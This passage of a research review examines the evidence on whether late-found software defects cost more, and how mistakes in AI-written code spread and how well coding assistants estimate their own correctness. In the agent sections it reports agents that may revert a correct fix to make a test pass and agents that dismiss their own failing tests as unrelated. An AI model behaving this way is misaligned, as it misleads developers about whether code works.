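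The software writer Hillel Wayne goes further in *I ****ing hate Science* (Computer Things, 2021), saying that the IBM study doesn't exist and that, as far as anybody knows, the chart is "completely made up". That is possible, but Bossavit's evidence doesn't establish it, because the instructor could have had real figures from another source. Nobody can trace the chart's figures, and that is reason enough not to use them in a formula.

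Boehm's curve could be correct even if the IBM ratios are worthless, and Bossavit considers Boehm's work more credibly sourced. But Menzies and colleagues traced the citations supporting the curve and found that nearly all of them ended at Boehm's 1981 book or related work. They could identify only nine sources of evidence from real projects, including the four that Boehm had used. They also examined a table in a 2004 report on NASA projects, which listed nine sets of ratios as the results of studies. Only Boehm's set was based on real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples and one was a pen-and-paper exercise.

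In SICPers' *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development*, a textbook writer admits to having described a table of defect costs from one of McConnell's books as the result of a survey, and to having no idea where the survey came from. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026), a position paper about checking labelled data, still cites the old ratios, with multipliers of up to 100, as empirical support. It adds that someone needs to test whether the principle applies to labelling.

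Ladkin (2018) defends the curve in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, but agrees that nobody has proved it. Ladkin argues that one change to the requirements probably causes several changes to the design, each of which causes several changes to the code, and each of those causes several changes to the tests. Nobody knows these multipliers, but they are unlikely to be 1 or 100,000. Boehm looked carefully and suggested 4.6 per phase, and others have said 10. Ladkin thinks people who have to make decisions are better off with a rough number than with none.

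This is a reasonable way to run a business, but compounding magnifies the error in a rough multiplier. Over three phases, a multiplier of 4.6 becomes 97 and a multiplier of 10 becomes 1,000. Counting changes also leaves out how long each one takes. Renaming a function that appears in 200 places is 200 changes, but a modern editor can make them all with one command. Menzies and colleagues suggest that better tools of this sort may have flattened the cost curve since the days of punch cards. The rule of thumb does at least predict that a requirements mistake found in testing, three phases later, should cost roughly 100 times as much as one found straight away.

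### What 171 projects recorded

Menzies and colleagues tested the effect on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, consumer applications and medical devices. All used the Team Software Process, in which developers plan in detail, inspect one another's work and log their time with a stopwatch. For each defect, the developers recorded the phase in which it was introduced and the phase in which it was removed. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six, 4,200 lines of code and 95 recorded defects.

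A defect was any change needed to make a product correct after its author had finished it. A typing error counted if a reviewer found it, but not if the author noticed it while still writing. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation.

Menzies and colleagues calculated the fix time by dividing all the time people logged for a review, an inspection or a round of testing, including repairs, by the number of defects it removed. For example, if three people spend 30 minutes inspecting a design and remove nine defects, the total is 90 minutes of work, or 10 minutes per defect. The developers had also estimated the time to find and fix each defect individually, but Menzies and colleagues preferred the broader measure because the individual estimates left out meetings and the running of tests.

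This choice affects the ratios in ways that partly offset each other. When a long round of testing finds a single defect, that defect appears to take a great deal of effort, which should exaggerate the effect of late discovery, as Menzies and colleagues acknowledge. But shared overhead can hide a rise in repair effort. If every defect carries 9 minutes of overhead, and the repair itself grows from 1 minute to 5, the total grows only from 10 minutes to 14. Averaging within a session has a similar effect, because one difficult bug found alongside eight typing errors appears in the data as nine fairly easy defects.

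The table gives the median minutes per defect. The earliest check is the first review or inspection with enough defects to report. Unit tests run one piece of code, integration tests run several pieces together, system tests run the whole product, and acceptance tests involve its users. A dash means the paper gives no figure, because it shows only combinations with at least 30 defects.

| Phase in which the defect arose | Earliest check | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
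|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 | – |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | – |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

Requirements defects took 2.54 times as long to fix in integration testing as in requirements review. Coding defects took 1.6 times as long to fix in acceptance testing as in code review. Some late defects were quicker to fix than early ones, such as requirements defects fixed in unit testing. Planning defects fixed in unit testing were the only group whose fix time differed statistically from that of the same type of defect in other phases. They took three times as long to fix as planning defects in requirements review.

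One of Boehm's charts shows a 40-fold increase between requirements and acceptance testing, and Ladkin's rule of thumb implies an even steeper one. The increases in these projects are far smaller, even for the slowest defects, at least as measured by the 90th percentile (the time that only a tenth of defects exceeded). For requirements defects, that time rose from 42 minutes in requirements review to 126 in system testing, again a factor of 3.

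Menzies and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence for the delayed issue effect. That is fair under their demanding definition, which counts fixing a defect in a late phase as "very much more" difficult only if it takes longer than the sum of the times for all the earlier phases. A steady increase of 50% would not qualify.

The fix times also varied widely. Requirements defects removed in system testing took a median of 24 minutes to fix, but the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 108 minutes. With that much variation, a real doubling could easily fail to reach statistical significance. In all four rows with a figure for integration testing, that figure is 1.4 to 2.5 times the one for the earliest check. The data are therefore compatible with a mild rise in fix times, but not with a hundredfold rise.

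It is less clear how far this extends beyond the 171 projects. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed and teaches the Team Software Process, and it employed two of the paper's four authors, as they disclose. Teams that choose such a disciplined method may differ from other teams. The teams studied removed 44% of their defects before coding began, and their careful records may make the remaining defects easier to trace. The projects were also short, and a small team can't build very much on top of a mistake in 61 days. Menzies and colleagues looked for a steeper rise in subsets of the projects, but the subsets were too small to be conclusive. The records end in 2014, before AI coding assistants, so they cover code that people wrote.

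The biggest gap is that the data stop at delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier studies reported huge increases even before delivery, so finding none there is evidence against those studies. This is a good answer to someone defending Boehm's curve, but it doesn't help the shop, which needs to know what happens when an error reaches customers.

Menzies and colleagues don't rule out the effect. They suggest that it may be a relic of older technology, may be confined to very large systems, or may be suppressed by modern methods and tools, and they say that each explanation still needs testing. The paper changed some minds. Wilson (2021), reviewing it in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, describes teaching the exponential curve for more than twenty years before deciding that it was wrong. All four undergraduate software engineering textbooks that Wilson still owned also taught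 the curve.

### Averages and the rare expensive defect

The loss L is an average, and in the payment example the typical 10-minute error contributed little to it. The medians from the 171 projects could similarly leave out most of the loss.

One of Menzies's co-authors has published averages. Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, studied 35 projects at three companies that used the Team Software Process. The main subject was static analysis, which means scanning code for errors without running it, but Nichols also reports the average time to fix a defect in each phase. Converted to minutes, some of the figures are as follows:

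| Company's field | Code review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 5 | 26 | 31 | 236 |
| Business intelligence | 5 | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| Design automation | 8 | 19 | 26 | 13 |

At the avionics company, a defect took about 44 times as long to fix in system testing as in code review, similar to the ratios Boehm reported. At the other two, it took about 1.7 times as long, so a designer who pooled all three would get a ratio that didn't describe any of them. All three companies used the same general method and kept the same kinds of records, so the difference probably lies in their products and how they tested them.

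Nichols also gives repair times for defects found once the product was in use, but they are erratic. The average was more than four hours in business intelligence, about half an hour in design automation and about two minutes in avionics. Two minutes is hard to believe as a typical time to repair aircraft software, and a few unusual records may have produced that average.

Even the 236 minutes may not be due to delay. Code reviewers catch mistakes that are visible in the code, while system testers catch those that appear only when everything runs together, which might have taken hours to understand even on the day someone wrote them. To measure the effect of delay alone, a researcher would have to fix the same defect early in one copy of a project and late in another. None of these studies did that; they all compare defects found early with different defects found late.

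Wayne also concludes from the research, tentatively, that late bugs cost more, largely because some kinds of bug are expensive and those tend to be design problems. In one analysis Wayne mentions, the bugs that took six days or more to fix included unexpected interactions between features and unacceptable performance across the whole system. The wrong payment unit is a one-line mistake, but it is more like these design problems than like a typing error, because other code has to use the same unit.

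Derek Jones, who analyses software engineering data, plotted about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a post on Jones's blog, Shape of Code. Fix time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. By this rule, a defect found four phases later takes twice as long to fix as one found after one phase, and a defect found nine phases later takes three times as long. If fix time instead multiplied by 4.6 with each phase, the defect found after four phases would take 97 times as long as the one found after one.

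The data come from a public collection that Jones and Nichols (2021) describe in *The CESAW dataset*. The project was apparently one of the avionics company's five, since those were the safety-critical ones. Fix time in these records includes finding the defect, changing the code and rerunning the tests, so it measures repair effort fairly directly.

Jones's result is only a trend in one project. Jones assumed that all neighbouring phases are equally far apart and decided which sub-phases belonged to which phase. A better model might replace the square root, though Jones doubts that it would remove the upward trend. Many of the fixes took less than five minutes, because teams on safety-critical projects record small mistakes that other teams would correct without writing them down.

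For teams that don't work in phases, Jones also suggests measuring distance by the number of other pieces of code that depend on the mistake. This would suit a coding agent better, because an agent can go through design, coding and testing in a few minutes. However, the plot doesn't test this measure.

Jones also objects that finding a mistake early can cost more than finding it late. People who won't read a requirements document carefully may be willing to try the finished program, and some coding mistakes show up only when the parts run together. A ratio of repair costs does not include the cost of finding the mistakes.

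### Defects found after release

The largest recent comparison involving defects that reach users comes from open-source software. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 defects that surfaced after release with 7,128 from the same projects that developers had caught before release. They measured the time between the opening and closing of each issue, the public record of a bug report and its discussion.

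In C and C++, the median closing time was 14 days for pre-release defects and 25 for post-release defects. In Java, it was 14 and 28 days. The most common closing time in C and C++ was the same day for pre-release defects and 84 days for post-release defects, while in Java it did not differ between the two groups. The median number of people involved was two for both groups in C and C++, and in Java it was two for pre-release defects and three for post-release defects.

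Closing times measure elapsed time, so they can't establish Cotroneo and colleagues' claim that post-release defects in C and C++ are "significantly more expensive to fix". An issue that stayed open for 25 days may have taken a volunteer one hour to fix. Cotroneo and colleagues also compared the repairs, using 23 measures of how each fix changed the size and complexity of the code. Only six measures differed by even a small amount in C and C++, and only two in Java. These results give no sign that post-release repairs are many times larger, though they don't prove that the effort was the same, since a developer can search for days and then change one line.

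The way the researchers sorted the defects may also explain part of the difference. They inferred from each issue whether the defect had escaped into a release. They treated phrases such as "steps to reproduce" as signs of a post-release defect, and mentions of failed automated tests as signs of a pre-release one. When the wording wasn't enough, they checked whether the person who reported the defect belonged to the project. The sorting seems to have worked well, since their manual check of 400 issues found only 12 errors. But a developer who opens an issue about a failing test may already be fixing it, while a stranger's report must wait until someone reads it and reproduces the problem. Two extra weeks of waiting could produce the same medians even if every repair took the same effort.

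These data don't give a reliable estimate of the escape rate, the share of wrong guesses that get past tests and review. The full collection contained 7,128 post-release defects and 186,392 pre-release ones, so fewer than 4% of the recorded defects had escaped. But Cotroneo and colleagues discarded every issue they couldn't classify confidently, and people fix many early mistakes without ever opening an issue. The collection also leaves out defects that nobody has found yet.

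Closing time runs from the report of a defect, which may come long after the defect was introduced. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) examines the whole period from introduction to fix in two widely studied collections of real faults. There and in earlier research, developers fixed many faults on the same day or within a week, but most of the others stayed in the system much longer, sometimes for months or years. The method underestimates these lifetimes because it counts back only as far as the fault can still be reproduced.

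Elapsed time increases L only to the extent that damage or dependent code builds up while the defect remains. If a bug charges one customer a day 80 cents for an 80-euro order, the shop loses €79.20 a day, which comes to about €1,100 after 14 days and €1,980 after 25. The repair takes ten minutes in either case. A slightly misplaced button could stay on the page for the same 25 days and cost almost nothing. Lifetimes and closing times don't measure how fast damage or dependent code builds up.

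Delivering a fix can also cost more than making it. In a reply to a reader, Jones points out that a device without a suitable connection may have to go back to the manufacturer, or someone may have to visit the customer. An online shop, by contrast, can replace its checkout page in minutes. So two errors that need the same repair can have very different values of R after release.

### Damage

None of these project records measure damage directly, but a figure from Boehm and Basili suggests that a few defects may cause most of it. In an analysis of nine large IBM products, about 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime. On average, each of those defects caused about 3,000 times as much downtime as one of the others.

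If damage is that concentrated, most projects will have too few defects to measure it. If the same 0.3% applied to the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied, a project with the median 95 defects would have about a 75% chance of containing none of the very damaging ones. Pooling all 171 projects would include many of these defects, but they would still be far too rare to affect a median or a 90th percentile. The logs also ended before any of them could have harmed a customer.

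The IBM figure shouldn't go straight into a calculation of L, because Boehm and Basili give no details of the analysis and downtime is only one kind of damage. An error in payment code that charges 80 cents for an 80-euro order causes no downtime, so it would count as harmless if downtime were the only measure.

Boehm and Basili's example of a commercial billing system is closer to the shop. They count lost sales, lost working time, extra customer service, lawsuits and customers who don't come back as losses from defects, and write that together these roughly equal the cost of developing and maintaining the software over its lifetime. Repairs are only part of that cost, so the losses would exceed the cost of repairs. The example belongs to a cost model, and they don't say which billing systems, if any, it came from. But if it is roughly right, a team that estimated L from repair times alone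 would set its threshold too low for code that handles money.

The effort needed to repair a defect can also be almost unrelated to the damage it does. Menzies and colleagues did not record how severe each defect was, but they mention the Mars Climate Orbiter as a case where a small error did enormous harm. NASA lost the spacecraft in 1999 because one program supplied a quantity in imperial units and another expected metric ones. Correcting that mistake would not have been a large programming job at any stage.

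*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) compares Boehm's figures with those of Menzies and colleagues and suggests that costs probably rise most when a mistake has become part of the architecture, a contract or stored data. The paper describes this as a judgement, not a measured result, but it fits the payment example, where correcting the line leaves the wrong amounts in the order database.

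## Studies of AI-written code: how a wrong guess spreads

Most of the defects in those project records came from people who needed weeks to build on a mistake. A coding agent can do the same in an afternoon, but it can also repair the damage faster, so older figures for L may be too low or too high.

### How the wrong unit spreads

Suppose the payment function takes cents, but the agent that wrote the checkout page assumed euros. The agent put the payment call in a helper function, which the gift card and subscription code now also calls. If every caller passes euros, multiplying by 100 inside the helper corrects them all. But if the subscription code already compensates for the error, as the sales report did, that change would charge subscribers a hundred times too much.

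The refund code contains its own copy of the mistake, so someone has to correct it separately. A text search will find an exact copy but may miss one with different variable names. Correcting only one copy can also be worse than correcting neither. While both pieces of code are wrong, a customer pays 80 cents and gets 80 cents back. If someone corrects only the checkout page, the customer pays 80 euros and still gets 80 cents back.

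The agent also wrote a test that checks for the number 80 for an 80-euro order. When a developer corrects the checkout code, this test fails, and the next agent to see the failure may restore the mistake to make the test pass. Changing the test takes a minute once somebody has worked out that the error is in the test.

A developer can find and edit the helpers, copies and tests in the project's files, but stored data is harder to correct. The order table recorded 80 for an 80-euro order before the repair and records 8,000 after it, so the same column now mixes euros and cents. A script can convert the old rows if somebody knows exactly when the repair went live and no other program has written to the table, but it can't recall the receipts or collect the missing money.

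Finally, a later agent reads the checkout page, the refund code and the test, which all agree on euros. It may reasonably be more confident than the first agent was, although all three come from the same guess. Correcting the files is enough for an agent that starts afterwards, but one already at work may still have the old assumption in its conversation or saved notes.

### Agents that extend their own code

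Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how agents perform when nobody checks their work between requests. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code every time, but the agent never learned the results. The ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains passed every test at the end.

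That drop doesn't prove that mistakes spread. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 36% of the time. It is more informative to look at how often an agent completes its next request, depending on how many earlier ones are still failing:

| Model | No earlier failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
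| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

Some of this decline occurs because hard projects produce more failures of every kind. Cuadron and Gupta therefore gave agents the same requests on the developers' own correct code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often on that code than on code containing a mistake they had missed. When their own code had passed the hidden tests, agents did nearly as well on it as on human code, with an average difference of one percentage point.

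The effect is larger when each request depends closely on the last. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features, each in stages. Agents passed a stage's new tests 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage and 22.6% of the time if they had failed it. The gap is still about 44 points when agents are compared on the same stage of the same task, but this comparison doesn't account for weaker agents being more likely to have failed the previous stage. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, by contrast, a request may have little to do with the one before it. The difference between the two studies fits the suggestion, from research on defects in human-written code, that the amount of dependent code matters more than the time that has passed.

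In *FeatureArc*, agents showed no sign of having spotted the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Only 14 of the 525 runs that included a failed stage ended with a working feature.

The agents' own tests did little to show whether their code was correct. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with a passing test of their own, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, hardly more than the 50.4% for all stages. Wang and colleagues also found 239 stages where the agent had started from sound code, tested every requirement and passed its own tests, yet failed the hidden ones. The most common cause was faulty logic or a misread specification, and an agent's own tests can contain the same mistake. When an agent's last test failed, the agent usually dismissed the result as unrelated or as an older problem (321 of 367 cases). It had run the same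 test on the code it started from in only 23 of those 321 cases.

A guess about design can also work at first and cause trouble later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems whose requirements grow over several checkpoints. One begins with a tool for searching Python files and later adds other programming languages. An agent that builds Python-only logic into the first version passes the first checkpoint but then has to rewrite much of its work.

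The best of the 15 models tested met the new requirements at 28.1% of checkpoints, but met the old and new requirements together at only 14.8%. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, which includes newer models, the best figure for meeting both is 16.3%. The amount of duplicated code nearly doubled from the start of a problem to the end, which leaves more places to search for a copied mistake. The average cost of running an agent for one checkpoint rose 2.2-fold over the same span, but this is harder to interpret because later checkpoints also ask for different features and give the agent more code to read.

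These tests probably understate the damage a mistake can do in a real shop, because they run in isolated containers with no customers to charge or years of past orders to convert.

### Mistakes in the conversation and in the code

An agent could also go wrong by imitating its own earlier errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though they scored only whether it had updated the previous turn's total correctly. Larger models were also affected.

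However, models that reason at length before answering were unaffected. Today's coding agents mostly use such models, so imitation is probably not the main reason they fail after a mistake. Adding numbers is also very different from writing software.

The mistake in the code itself seems to matter more than the conversation history. Cuadron and Gupta's agents began every request in a fresh conversation and still failed more often on faulty code. Restarting an agent without telling it that something was wrong did not help it recover. A team that suspects the payment unit is wrong shouldn't expect a new session to fix the problem, since the new agent will read the same files.

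### After the code is merged

Benchmarks show how a wrong guess spreads when nobody intervenes. In real projects, people and other agents review and change the code, but researchers can rarely tell which lines began as wrong guesses.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It measured how each group changed over time, so that a general trend in software wouldn't count as an effect of Cursor. The adopting projects wrote much more code for about two months, then returned to roughly their usual pace. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed higher. Duplication did not rise significantly.

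Most of the extra warnings seem to come from having more code. After He and colleagues accounted for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Rising complexity predicted slower work later. These projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when its agent features were new or didn't yet exist, so the figures may not apply to current agents.

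In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran code checkers before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits (saved sets of changes) in 6,299 projects, then checked whether each new problem was still in the project's latest version. Of the problems they could track, 22.7% were. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Projects seem to remove most problems fairly soon and leave the rest for a long time, but this is only a rough reading because the older and newer problems come from different commits.

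The time taken to fix a problem varied widely. One project removed a poorly handled error within hours, while another took 42 days to remove an undefined variable that crashed the program whenever that code ran. Nearly 90% of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. A code checker would not normally flag a payment of 80 instead of 8,000, because both are valid numbers. The 22.7% therefore doesn't estimate how many wrong guesses survive.

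In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) compared agent-written code with human code by tracking every line added to 182 projects over about a year. Later edits replaced or removed agent-written lines about as often as human ones, but bug fixes and other corrections changed agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human lines.

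*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found a smaller difference between agent and human code. The study followed 648,959 lines from 215 projects and found that agent code was not modified sooner than human code. Corrections made up 35.6% of the changes to agent code and 32.5% of the changes to human code.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers then ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how far such results depend on the method. In 15 of the 22 versions that compared code from Devin, an autonomous agent, with human code across projects, Devin's code changed sooner. That number fell to 3 when the statistics allowed for similarities between lines from the same project. The researchers also applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data and found that the result about corrections depended on how they sorted changes into bug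 fixes and other work.

So it is unclear whether agent code needs more correction than human code. The answer may not matter much for setting a threshold. A line can survive for a year because it is right or because nobody has noticed that it is wrong, and these studies can't separate the two cases.

They also miss errors that agents correct before saving a commit. In one project written entirely by AI, *Between the Commits* (2026) found such corrections in 15 of 105 instances of writing code. Four of the errors were in the code itself, eight were in tests, and in the other three the agent had failed to update a test after a correct change. To calculate the ratio of late to early repair effort, researchers need data on these easy, early repairs, but the project's commit history doesn't record them.

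### Reviewers who miss the mistake

A reviewer can stop a wrong guess before anything depends on it. In the earlier experiment, programmers recognised only about half of the false machine-written statements about code, so human review will miss some mistakes. Review still seems to help. Xia and Miller found that for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, agent-written lines changed about 6% more often relative to human-written ones. Projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways, so the missing reviews may not be the cause.

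Using a second model as the reviewer has not solved the problem. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models pairs of implementations of the same request, one correct and one wrong, without saying which was which. The models judged 53% of the implementations correctly, barely better than guessing. Seven models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

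Reviewers may do much better when the mistake is visible in the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude always caught all five planted textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step too soon. When the code broke a convention of its field, such as the correct way to divide an insurance premium over part of a year, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was and which model reviewed the code. These percentages are rough because each experiment used only five functions. The payment unit is this kind of convention, and a reviewer who sees only the checkout page has no way to know it.

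None of these experiments varied how confident the assistant sounded, so they can't show whether a reviewer would catch more errors if the assistant expressed doubt. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that poor explanations made programmers less accurate and more confident.

### Cheaper repairs

The case for a lower threshold is that agents can now do much of the repair work. If an agent can find every copy of the wrong unit, update the tests and write a script to convert the old orders, a late error takes less of a developer's time than it used to. In Xia and Miller's data, agents already made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines. AI-written commits in Liu and colleagues' data removed slightly more code smells than they introduced.

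Cuadron and Gupta also found that agents told only that verification had failed repaired a third to a half of their mistakes in one attempt. Once a mistake was repaired, the next request was no more likely to fail than on code that had always been correct. Giving this message after every failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. However, the repairs also made it 3 to 9 percentage points more likely that a previously passing test would break during a chain.

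Each further attempt helped less. Two of the models still left more than 40% of the mistakes uncorrected after up to eight rounds of the same message. Telling a model once which tests had failed worked about as well as telling it three times that something was wrong.

All of this depends on somebody or something detecting the error. Without a message, agents repaired only 8–30% of newly failing tests during the next request, compared with 28–60% after a message. The agents in *FeatureArc* repaired the earlier error in 34 of the 50 stages where they noticed it, but they didn't notice it in more than 900 others. Some kinds of error are also harder to leave to an AI to fix. Liu and colleagues found that AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed, and *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that some domain-specific or complex bugs still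 need a person.

The effect of faster repairs on the threshold depends on what makes up the loss. In the payment example, L was 47 minutes, of which 30 came from errors that reached customers, and hardly any of those 30 minutes were spent programming. Even if agents cut the other 17 minutes to zero, L would still be 30 minutes, and the threshold for guessing rather than staying silent would fall only from 82% to 75%.

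An internal tool that charges nobody is different. Suppose 80% of its errors take 10 minutes to repair and the rest take 60. If a correct guess still saves 10 minutes, L is 20 minutes and the threshold is 67%. If agents cut every repair to a quarter of its original time, L falls to 5 minutes and the threshold to 33%. R stays at 6 because early and late repairs have become faster by the same factor, so a team that looked only at R would miss the change in the threshold.

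### The missing cost ratio

None of these studies measures R for AI-written code. Cuadron and Gupta come closest, because they compare later work on repaired and unrepaired mistakes, but they count failed requests, not the work needed to fix them. A failed request might need a one-line correction or two days of work. *SlopCodeBench* reports costs in dollars, but for adding features. The repository studies record when a line changed or whether a problem survived, but not how long anyone spent on it.

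The two-copy experiment missing from the studies of human-written software would also work here. A developer and an agent would correct the same wrong guess before the next request in one copy and after ten more requests in the other. Researchers would then compare the developer's time and the cost of running the agent in each copy. Cuadron and Gupta's published chains already contain suitable sequences of requests. The experiment would still not measure refunds or lost customers.

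## Tests of confidence: can the assistant tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A team that knows g and L exactly still needs an estimate of p, which the assistant has to produce before anyone tests the code. Small errors in that estimate matter. In the payment example, the threshold is 82% when L is 47 minutes, so the estimate has to separate answers that are right 95% of the time from answers that are right 80% of the time.

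Most of the tests described here used models from 2024 and 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Current models solve more of the same problems, so their results on these tests will differ. But several of the methods fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's capability.

### Four sources of confidence

A language model gives each token a probability as it writes. The simplest confidence score is an average of these probabilities, usually the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n probabilities. Taking the root keeps a long program from scoring lower merely because it is long. The score takes almost no extra computation, but some providers don't reveal the probabilities.

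Averaging token probabilities can hide doubt about the one choice that matters. Suppose an assistant writes 200 tokens of checkout code. The token that decides between euros and cents has a probability of 0.5, and the other 199 each have a probability of 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.987, only slightly below the 0.99 it would be if every token had a probability of 0.99. The lowest token probability is 0.5, which does reflect the doubt, but it would also be 0.5 if the only doubt were about what to name a variable.

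A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had models choose one of six confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In another version, the researchers asked the model whether the code was correct and used the probability it gave to the word "True" as the measure of confidence. Both methods take little compute, but a model that has misunderstood the request will probably judge its code against the same misunderstanding.

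Another kind of score measures how much several attempts at a task agree. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) propose having a model write 64 programs and 64 tests for a task, running the programs on the tests, and grouping the programs whose outputs match. Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs instead of running them, because the databases or libraries that the code needs aren't always available.

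Suppose the assistant writes the payment call and then writes it ten more times. Eight of the eleven versions, including the original, use cents, and three use euros. One score is the share of extra versions that agree with the original, which is seven out of ten, or 0.7. Functional entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how widely the versions are spread across groups, here cents and euros, where P is each group's share of the versions. Dividing it by log 11 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.76. A score that uses only the number of groups gives 0.9. The same eleven versions can therefore score above or below an 82% threshold, depending on the formula. The last two scores would be the same even if the original were one of the three versions that use euros, because they measure doubt about the task rather than about the original answer.

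No formula helps if every version makes the same mistake, as with Mehta's repeated wrong patches.

Finally, a second model can judge the code. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, asking it for a verdict worked little better than guessing. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, instead trained a probe, a small classifier whose input is the internal values that the second model computes as it processes the code. The second model can be far smaller than the one that wrote the code, and the probe can score individual lines.

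### Ten guesses

Two common measures of how well a score matches reality are expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose an assistant makes ten guesses:

| Stated confidence | Guesses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 |

Calculating ECE means sorting the answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The gaps here are 0.15 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.175.

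The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The ten guesses have a Brier score of 0.23. Lower is better for both measures.

Six of the ten guesses are correct, so an assistant that gave all ten a confidence of 60% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the estimates' Brier score to the score from always giving the average accuracy. It is 0 when the estimates do no better than that average, and here it is only 0.04.

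Researchers often measure ranking with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The expected AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The ten guesses have an AUROC of 0.71.

In the payment example, overconfidence makes the assistant guess when it should ask. If L is 47 minutes, an answer with a true 95% chance of being correct gains an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 47 = 7.15 minutes. That is slightly more than the 7 minutes gained by asking, so the assistant guesses. But only 80% of its "95%" answers are correct, so the average gain is actually 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 47 = −1.4 minutes. On average, each guess leaves the developer 8.4 minutes worse off than asking would have.

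### Recalibration

The obvious fix is to replace each score with the percentage of past answers with that score that were correct. In the example, 95% becomes 80% and 60% becomes 40%. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. The assistant also stops making guesses with an expected loss, because 80% is below the 82% threshold.

However, the four correct answers and the wrong one that used to score 95% now all score 80%, so no threshold can keep the four and drop the one, and the AUROC is still 0.71. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) makes the general argument that recalibration leaves the order of the answers unchanged if it always maps higher scores to higher scores. A team that answers the most confident 60% of requests will then answer exactly the same ones as before. Some recalibration methods can also merge nearby scores, which creates ties but adds no information.

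Rathnasuriya and Yang tested recalibration on models that classify existing code as vulnerable or defective, not on models that write code. For one score from a model called CodeBERT, recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 12.9% to about 2.2% but barely changed how well the score ranked answers. They measured ranking by the average accuracy on the remaining answers as the model rejects more and more of them, which stayed near 0.754. In defect prediction, recalibration brought the ECE of another type of score below 1%, but that score still ranked answers worse than other scores did.

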